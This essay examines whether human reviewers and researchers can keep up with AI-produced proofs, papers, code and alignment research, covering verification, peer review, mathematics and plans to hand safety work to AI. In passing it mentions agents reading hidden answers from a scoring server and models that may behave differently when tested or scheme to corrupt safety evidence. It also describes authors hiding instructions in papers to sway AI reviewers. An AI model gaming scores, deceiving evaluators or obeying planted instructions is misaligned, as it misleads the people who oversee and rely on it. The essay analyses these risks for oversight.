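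EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that Claude's proofs cover only particular entry points into the libraries and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They show that the program finishes normally, but not that it gives the right answer. A program that was supposed to read a document but ignored it and returned a blank page could satisfy the same specification.

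A proof checker cannot establish whether a specification is the right one. As Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and to modelling the system correctly. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also know it well.

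People still have much less to check than before. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a project on the messaging app Signal. The proof checker takes as given about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. People therefore have to trust a text about 250 times shorter than the proof. But 26,000 lines is a lot to read, and one mistake in them could make many of the proofs irrelevant to the real app.

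Counting accepted proofs can be very misleading if nobody looks at the specifications. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. On a standard set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But about 95% of the accepted programs contained no formal condition on their output, so the verifier had none to check. Only 1.9% had a condition that used a definition from the specification. The programs may well have been correct, but the label "verified" was not evidence that they were.

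Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always linked the promise to the specification. Still, 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests, which suggests that some specifications did not capture what the user wanted. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a non-negative answer. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would therefore pass verification.

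Mathematicians have less trouble with this, because the statement of a theorem is usually short enough for experts to check, even when an AI system has written a very long proof. Alignment researchers could benefit too, wherever they can specify exactly what they want. They could prove that a program calculates scores correctly, that the software monitoring an agent will not crash, or that an agent cannot read hidden answers from the scoring server, as agents in the weak-to-strong experiments did. Such proofs would save people some checking.

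Nobody yet knows how to write "this model is not scheming" as a precise property of a network with billions of parameters. Researchers could instead formalize a proxy, such as passing an honesty test. But even if a company proved that its model would pass the test on every possible input of a certain length, someone would still have to judge whether passing means that the model is honest.

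## Can human reviewers keep up with the volume?

Even correct results still have to be reviewed by people with limited time. When work arrives faster than they can review it, those running a review system can let the queue grow, limit what each author submits, recruit more reviewers, let reviewers spend less time on each piece, or have AI do some of the reviewing. Preprint servers, conferences and software companies have tried different combinations of these since AI made papers and code easier to write.

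### More papers, and a cap

arXiv is a website where researchers, especially in physics, mathematics and computer science, post preprints, which are papers they make public before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not check whether the results are right. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. The last of those months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave these figures when announcing that from 1 October nobody could submit more than two papers a month.

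Boboris explained that there used to be a practical limit on how many papers one person could write, so moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. AI has weakened that limit, and the cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Submissions still rose after the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the cap by, since submissions might have risen more without it, but the rule has obvious gaps. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to spread submissions among co-authors. It also doesn't limit growth from people who submit only one or two papers a month.

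Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time, rather than the amount of science people do, now determines how fast science enters the record. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight can move from one question to the next in days. Authors can post their papers elsewhere, so the cap slows arXiv more than it slows science. But arXiv's screening is about the lightest review there is. If moderators struggle to decide whether papers belong on the site, referees will struggle more to judge whether the papers are correct.

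### When good writing stops being a clue

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how much more scientists write once they use AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To identify AI-assisted text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, then compared the change in that author's submissions with the change among similar authors whose abstracts showed no signs of AI use.

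AI users went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, 43% to 89% depending on the server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that AI mainly made writing in English easier.

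Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to show cause and effect. An author has to post a paper before anyone can flag it for AI use, so someone entering a productive spell is more likely to look like a new AI user just as their output rises. The data also end in mid-2024, before most of the surge on arXiv and before agents could run experiments.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and treated publication as a rough sign of quality. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. This finding matters more for review than their other one, because a referee with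 eighty papers and time for ten has to choose by skimming, and good writing used to be a useful clue.

If skimming no longer separates good papers from bad ones, referees will have to read each paper more closely, and they will get through fewer just as more arrive. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead. That would hurt the small, little-known groups that have the most to gain from cheap AI labour.

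*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) is more cautious. It examines changes in scientific writing, such as word variety and the density of technical terms, and concludes that the overall effect has been limited so far. But referees can have too much to read even if the writing style has changed little.

### Conferences find more reviewers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites a figure of 12,107 for 2025, so submissions roughly doubled in the following year.

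ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026, twice as many as the 3,260 it accepted in 2025. Submissions also roughly doubled and the acceptance rate stayed at about 27%, so a shortage of reviewers did not cap the number of accepted papers. The organisers found 17,886 reviewers for 2026, partly by requiring qualified authors to review other people's submissions. If each paper needed three reviews, each reviewer would have written about four on average.

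This works well when more papers come from more people. If AI lets the same people write twice as many papers, each of them has to write twice as many reviews. Volunteers are harder to find. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, invited 1,021 reviewers, most of whom it had previously rated highly, to judge workshop proposals, but recruited only 353.

Many reviewers now use AI themselves. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that the share of ICLR reviews that looked AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025. The size of the share depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two of them on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026:

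| Detector | Written by AI | Refined with AI | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors flagged AI use in more than half of the reviews. The number written entirely by AI is what matters for whether a person judged the paper, and the detectors' estimates of it differ almost fivefold.

At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether rules about reviewers' use of AI change the outcome of review. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and the senior reviewers who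 oversaw the process rated them very slightly higher.

Many reviewers ignored the rules, so we can't conclude from the experiment that AI has no effect on reviews. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Workload was a common reason. A detector classed only 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. If the detector is right, AI use was common in both groups and only somewhat higher under the permissive policy.

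The experiment also can't show whether the decisions were correct. Under either policy, reviewers had to read the body of a paper but not its appendices, where researchers often put the details needed to spot a flawed experiment.

### A company that reviewed less

Software companies keep better records of review than conferences do. Programmers propose a change to shared code in a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product.

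*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. They did so in ten months, going from 21 pull requests per developer per month to 44. The paper compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. It attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, but cannot determine how much of the rest AI caused.

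The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table starts with 100 pull requests in early 2025 and applies the percentages that He and colleagues report, so its counts are approximate.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
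| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| AI reviewed it (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

Reviews with comments increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the extra changes received either an approval without comment or an AI check. The number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold.

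Even so, developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers replaced it well. The harm may also take longer to appear. These measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, seems at first to show the opposite. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

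The two studies agree more closely than these figures suggest. Pull requests rose about 2.5-fold in the GitHub study and about twofold per developer at the company. Demirer and colleagues followed the work through to release, whereas He and colleagues stopped at pull requests, and most of the remaining gain disappeared between pull request and release. Evidently, after changes pass review, someone still has to test the product, polish it and work out what users want.

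Releases are also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain more than it used to and the 30% leaves out the contribution of agents that work without supervision. But app store data support the same conclusion. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra apps were poor or users had no more time to try them.

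Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's suggestion that companies move people to the late stages where work piles up. An alignment team could do this by moving researchers who no longer write code into reviewing the agents' work. That would help, but a team can reassign its researchers only once, while the number of agents can keep growing.

Together, the studies suggest that review limits output only while an organisation insists on it. The company removed that limit by reviewing less, apparently with little harm so far. Alignment researchers should be wary of copying it, because a wrong conclusion about a model's honesty may cause no problems until someone relies on it. A low rate of corrections would therefore be much less reassuring than it is for software.

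Some AI research code already gets little human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. For "fleet operators", people who run many agents, it fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use, so the agents can account for only part of the gap. The study covered only public code, and companies may review their internal code more or less carefully.

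### Can AI do the reviewing?

Human reviewers are fairly easy to beat at finding errors. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. GPT-4, now a very old model, could find some flaws.

This is also why agreement with human reviewers is a poor test of an AI reviewer. An AI system that agreed perfectly with those 79 reviews would have missed the flaw 78 times, although close agreement would still let a conference save labour. Planting errors in papers is a better test, but this only tests whether a reviewer can find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

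False alarms matter as well, because a person has to look into each one. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the flawed papers and 20% of the sound ones. People would have to read 260 papers instead of 1,000, but 20 flawed papers would pass without anyone reading them.

So far, most venues have used AI to support reviewers. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones more informative. Such comments improve reviews but do not help reviewers get through more papers, since revising takes time. Some venues go further. The journal TMLR has used language models to look for flaws in papers, and AAAI, another large AI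 conference, piloted AI-assisted review for its 2026 meeting.

Programmers have used AI reviewers for longer, with mixed results. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who reported that AI review improved quality and speed. But those who used it did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume. Teams with the worst backlogs may have been the most eager to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. At least one company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

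Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. ICML's organisers hid instructions in submissions to catch reviewers who gave the papers to a language model, and they identified several hundred reviews produced this way. An author can hide a request for praise in the same way. Authors who can run the AI reviewer themselves can keep revising a paper until it passes, whether or not the research has improved, and this may be harder to stop.

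The problem is worse when one model writes the paper and a copy of it does the review. Models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and the author's own checks make this harder to notice. Suppose a model can recognise 80 out of 100 kinds of mistake. It checks its draft and fixes all 80, leaving only the 20 it can't recognise. A copy of the model then reviews the paper and finds nothing. When the conference tests the same reviewer on papers by people, it still catches 80% of the mistakes, so the test greatly overstates how useful it is on papers its copies wrote. A different model that also recognises 80% of mistakes, but whose gaps are unrelated to the first model's, would find 16 of the 20.

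In practice, agents don't fix every mistake they could recognise, so a second copy of the same model can still catch some, as the lead agent did in the Princeton experiment. But a company that relies on AI review should use a reviewer from a different developer where it can, and test it on mistakes that the author's own checks missed. Using an outside reviewer is awkward for secret work, because the company would have to show its unpublished research to a competitor's model or run a weaker open one itself.

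### Who reviews alignment research?

Much alignment research is shared without first going through peer review. AI companies post results on their own blogs, and researchers post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where readers can comment but no referee has to approve a post. Other work appears as preprints or stays inside companies.

Public comments can be a very good form of review. For example, Jacob Pfau and Jan Leike discussed shared errors in the comments under Leike's essay. Readers could see both sides, which conferences often do not allow, and Pfau was an expert who had chosen to read the essay closely.

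Authors can post on a forum without waiting for review, but readers' time is still limited. An editor can count the papers waiting for a referee, but on a forum it is hard to tell whether a post without criticism survived careful reading or never received any. Forums also don't assign reviewers to every paper as conferences do, so a dull but important post may go unread. This is tolerable when people write the posts, because their colleagues and reputations bring in some readers. If agents wrote thousands of papers a month, most might have no human reader.

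Skipping peer review may lose less checking than it seems to, because conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments. Riché and Warncke found the confound in inoculation prompting by rerunning experiments, but they did so by choice, when other teams were already building on the method. Public posting made their check possible, but it did not make anyone responsible for checking the result before others relied on it.

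Work that stays inside a company has a smaller pool of reviewers, who share an employer, a deadline and often a view of the problem. An outside organisation can help, as METR did at Anthropic. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from them, so the check depends on evaluators with enough access, time and independence. A single evaluator also cannot read thousands of internal papers.

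A company needs people to review only the work it relies on when deciding whether to release a model. That could be much less than everything its agents write, if someone can identify the right papers. But if the reviewers haven't finished by the release date, the company has to postpone the release or act on work that no person has judged.

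## Do people have to understand the results?

A reviewer can accept a result without understanding why it holds, and an AI system can produce a result that no person understands. If research can continue without people understanding its results, then human understanding is not a bottleneck. Before AI, though, the need to understand results does seem to have slowed science. Mathematics in 2026 is an early example of what happens when results arrive much faster than people can understand them.

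### The burden of knowledge

Every researcher starts out knowing nothing, and the amount to learn keeps growing. Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Newcomers can train for longer, or they can specialise more narrowly and rely on teammates for the rest. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found signs of both in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. With each decade, inventors were about 0.6 years older at their first patent and teams were about 17% larger. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields.

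Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that the people behind Nobel-winning discoveries and other famous inventions were about six years older at the end of the 20th century than at the start. Fiercer competition for jobs could also have delayed careers, but physics was an exception in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics made much of the older knowledge less useful and young physicists did an unusually large share of the Nobel-winning work. The share done by people aged 30 or under peaked at 31% in 1923 (Jones and Weinberg, 2011).

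AI systems largely avoid this burden. A company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies that all know what it learned, whereas every student has to start from the beginning. Faster research would leave people with even more to learn, unless AI also made the results easier to learn.

Researchers also have trouble getting new ideas noticed in large fields. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

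Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too many papers to read make sense of new work by relating it to work they already know, so an idea unlike anything they know gets little attention. Their evidence is only a correlation. Fields grew over decades in which much else changed, and a stable list of classics may just mean that a field has matured. Citations also measure what researchers noticed rather than what they understood.

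### What happened when proofs became plentiful

Mathematics is a good test case because a proof checker can determine whether a proof written in a language such as Lean is valid. If progress is still slow even when proofs can be checked this way, something other than checking must be slowing it.

The supply of proofs jumped. In mid-2025, AI systems made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest. By December 2026, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

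People understood some of these results quickly. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scott Aaronson notes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that OpenAI supplied a companion paper in which leading mathematicians discussed the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved on the result within weeks. According to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, an OpenAI model completed a version in Lean, which a computer can check, only on 26 June, after spending three weeks writing 1.2 million lines of code. Experts could therefore explain the proof five weeks before a computer had fully checked it.

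The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to check than to understand. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It says that if such a map has a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant, which means that it can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed as a whole. Anthropic's model Fable helped find this map in three dimensions:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

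The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A map that sends three points to one has no inverse, so the conjecture is false. A patient student could check all this by hand.

The check does not explain why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which cancel. This makes the example look like "a massive miracle". Other people soon found a geometric explanation, and on 21 July Tao published a version that needs little algebraic geometry and has fewer surprises, though a few remain.

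### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems its model had tackled, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and another 27% in special cases, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. The paper puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

Even the simplest human part of the work took a long time. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, explains that AI-written Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it. By 12 November, mathematicians had not run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

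Understanding the proofs was harder. In the release, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractable. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that, apparently, almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by anyone. Aaronson also quoted messages from Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's spouse and a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz found that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, that its claims were scattered throughout and its citations often irrelevant, and that its central construction was new and seemed bizarre.

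Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), described a senior colleague who found a different paper, the solution to a favourite problem, unintelligible. As a journal editor, the colleague would have thrown it "straight into the bin". But Roman Sauer recognised a personal favourite technique in the solutions to two unrelated problems, according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses from the first days after the release.

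These first reactions show how unreadable the papers were, but not how long it would take to understand them. Bad writing is also a different problem from difficult ideas, and it should be easier to fix.

### Is it the theorem they announced?

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof before its release. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the committee planned to publish the Lean version first, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

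The committee spent most of its time on questions other than the logic of the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in their fourth statement, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission then passed. When the committee gave this account on 25 November, a month after the announcement, it was still planning meetings to help physicists understand the proof.

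People need to understand a theorem's statement even when they can leave the proof to a computer. The Yang–Mills statement took five leading experts several weeks, and an average mathematician might not have noticed that it was too weak.

The table shows how far people had got with each result and what followed.

| Result | Announced | What people understood | What came next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
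| Unit distance | 20 May | Experts could discuss the proof immediately | People improved it within weeks |
| Jacobian conjecture | By July | People had a geometric explanation by 21 July | Tao simplified the explanation |
| Unique Games | 6 October | Almost nothing after one day | Known consequences of the conjecture became theorems |
| Faster matrix multiplication | 6 October | Almost nothing after one day | AI proved on 24 November that no method can be fundamentally faster |
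| Yang–Mills | 26 October | The statement, after a month | The committee planned meetings about the proof |

The matrix result is the clearest sign that research can continue before people understand earlier results. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and computer scientists have been trying to find the lowest possible power since the late 1960s. In October, OpenAI's model brought it down to 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes learning at a dinner seven weeks later that OpenAI had proved 9/4 to be the lowest possible. The guests were still trying to absorb a different AI proof. OpenAI evidently didn't wait for people to digest the first matrix proof before producing the second, though the second may not have built much on the first, because a proof that nothing can beat 9/4 doesn't have to use the method that achieves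 it.

Some proofs are now too long for anyone to read in full, so people will have to get their understanding from something much shorter. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof of the hypothesis in November came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take one person about 24 working years.

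They may also have little incentive to write that shorter version. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls announcing a theorem on a conference slide without ever writing up the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to write up a proof. If universities reward the first proof and AI supplies it, few careers will depend on explaining it.

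### Using a result, extending it and staking safety on it

How much people have to understand depends on what they want to do with a result.

People need to understand only a theorem's statement to use it. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a certain kind of polynomial always has at least one influential variable. They also proved that, if this was true, quantum computers could not have a huge advantage over classical ones in how much of the input they need to look up to solve yes-or-no problems on most random inputs. Aaronson (2026) reported an AI proof of the conjecture on 8 November in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The result about quantum computers therefore became a theorem that day, without anyone having to follow the new proof.

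Using an experimental result is riskier than using a theorem, because a theorem states exactly when it applies. The claim "Inoculation prompting reduces reward hacking" leaves out which models and prompts it holds for, and for how long. Developers still can't tell in advance which harmless-looking prompts will undo the effect. In alignment research, people often need to understand why a method works to know when it will work.

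Researchers have to understand a result to extend it, but those researchers no longer have to be human. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the 372 solutions once they understand them, and calls this another reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. Leaving this work to AI is fairly safe where a computer can check each new step. Alignment claims have no such checker, so AI agents could build on a mistaken result for months. People would also find it hard to choose a direction for the next thousand experiments if they did not understand the last thousand.

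People most need to understand a result when safety depends on it. A company that releases a model has to judge whether evidence from tests and smaller models will hold in untested situations. Someone at the company should understand why the evidence applies to this model and what would make it fail, though no one needs to understand every experiment.

### Could a good track record replace understanding?

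Some people would say that requiring people to understand the results demands too much. Patients rely on scanners that neither they nor their doctors could build. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it reduced pain and inflammation until John Vane showed how in 1971. By then, decades of use had shown that it was effective. On this view, people should place the same trust in a model that has behaved well for long enough, whether or not anyone can explain it.

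This argument is strong when the tests resemble ordinary use and people can recover from failures. It also has a limit that is easy to calculate. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so 10,000 clean tests can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If people used the system a million times a day, it could still fail 300 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million tests. That may be acceptable for a mildly wrong answer, but not for a failure that could cause a catastrophe.

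The formula also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Doctors gave aspirin to children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness that follows viral infections. Aspirin's good record with most patients had hidden the danger to a few. A model's good test record could hide far more danger if the model can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

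Understanding is not a guarantee either. Vane's explanation of how aspirin works did not reveal the link to Reye's syndrome, which researchers discovered by comparing patients. Experts can also believe an explanation that is wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI-assisted proof has shown the existence of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out, and mathematicians think the old paper was mistaken. For safety, a developer would want both a record of good behaviour and an explanation of when that record would stop being a reliable guide.

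Perhaps AI could explain the results too. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra to state two basic properties of a component of the Unique Games proof, and the model assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. When OpenAI published ten earlier results, it included an AI-written account of how each proof was developed (Willison, 2026). That account drew on reasoning records that OpenAI did not publish, so outsiders could not compare it with them.

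An explanation can be clear and still leave out the real reason. In mathematics, a reader can test an explanation by turning it into a new proof and having a computer check it. An explanation of why a model is safe needs a different test, such as whether people unfamiliar with the work can use it to predict the results of new experiments. If they predict no better than people who haven't seen the explanation, it has given them little more than a feeling of understanding.

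### Alien science

Anthropic raised a related concern after its agents succeeded at weak-to-strong supervision. Its staff could still interpret what the agents had done and why, but over time the agents' ideas might become much harder to verify, or go wrong in ways that people struggle to notice, producing what Anthropic calls an "alien science".

Mathematics offers some evidence about how alien AI research is so far. Moshkovitz called the new construction "some alien craziness", but also expected people to learn a lot from it. The Jacobian counterexample looked inexplicable until someone found the geometry behind it, and Sauer found a familiar technique in an unfamiliar setting. None of these results is known to be beyond human understanding. But a few cases from one year can't show that people will be able to understand later results. These cases may also be easier to understand than most,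 since experts tend to talk about the proofs they made some progress with.

The same difficulty would do more damage in alignment research. A theorem with a sound Lean proof is true even if nobody understands it, though mathematicians lose an insight. But people can't tell whether an argument that a model is safe is correct unless someone understands it.

### Replacing a thousand papers with five

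Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. For example, if fifty experiments each gave a weak hint about when a model deceives people, an agent might design one new experiment that shows the same thing clearly. People could then read that experiment, rerun it and argue about it.

The score depends on how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies. Suppose the original research contains 200 experiments, each of which succeeded or failed. From descriptions of the experiments, the agent guesses 120 outcomes correctly. After reading five new studies, it guesses 180 correctly, so the studies supplied 60 of the 80 answers it was missing, or 75%. The baseline of 120 matters because a capable agent could guess many results without the studies. Developers could also train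 agents on the score to make them better at compactification.

Such training could go wrong if copies of one model both write the studies and make the predictions, because they may come to rely on phrasing that means more to them than to a human reader. The score would then rise while the studies became less useful to people. Using another developer's model to make the predictions would help, as would including people among the predictors.

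The average score can also hide the results that matter most. If 190 of the 200 experiments succeeded, an agent that learned only that the method usually works would be right 95% of the time and would miss all ten failures. In safety research, those ten may be the reason to read the studies. Researchers could give failures more weight in the score, but deciding how much is a fuzzy judgement.

A perfect score would not show that the original conclusions were true. If all 200 experiments used an honesty test that the model could recognise, the new studies would repeat the mistake. The mistake might still be easier to find, because a reader can question the assumptions of five studies but not of a thousand. Bowkis and colleagues also expect a smaller set of studies to make linked errors less of a problem, though a shared assumption would need as much checking as before.

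A harder test would use experiments that nobody had run when the agent wrote the new studies. An agent could do well on old results by packing as many answers as possible into the studies, but to do well on new ones it would have to capture something about why they come out as they do. If people made the predictions, the test would measure their comprehension directly. It wouldn't take an enormous effort, since a hundred predictions would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about eight percentage points. But researchers could include only experiments that are safe to run.

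## What do these limits mean for plans to have AI do alignment research?

In 2022, before there were AI agents that could do alignment research, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. Leike still argues that people would only have to align a system about as good as a human researcher. Under his plan, they could check its work because judging research is usually easier than producing it.

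OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team. The team hoped to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and solve the main technical problems within four years. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its checks would catch them. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, reportedly without giving it most of the promised chips, so the failure is weak evidence that the plan couldn't work. Leike moved to Anthropic, whose agents have since done part of what the team intended, on problems where results can be clearly scored.

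### Where the plans stand

Bowkis and colleagues examine the current version of this plan, in which each agent helps people assess the next. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor should be able to do the research needed to align it.

People's role shrinks over time. At first they set the targets, judge what the experiments mean and write the safety assessment. Later, agents invent the research directions and metrics and draft much of the assessment, while people evaluate the results, as a funding body evaluates the work it has funded. The process depends on the first agent not scheming, because if it were, it could corrupt the evidence about every later agent.

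Joshua Clymer's 2025 essay on "passing the buck" to AI considers the last step, when people stop checking the AI's work. Its conditions are, broadly, that the agents are at least as good at safety work as the people they replace, and that people have strong grounds to trust them with it. The second condition requires another overall safety assessment, so people still have to make the fuzzy judgement one last time, when mistakes would be hardest to reverse.

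*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) tracks how far companies have handed over work, review and decisions to AI. AI already does most of the work, with Claude writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Review is also shifting to AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decisions have shifted least. People still set the broad direction and approve releases, but the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

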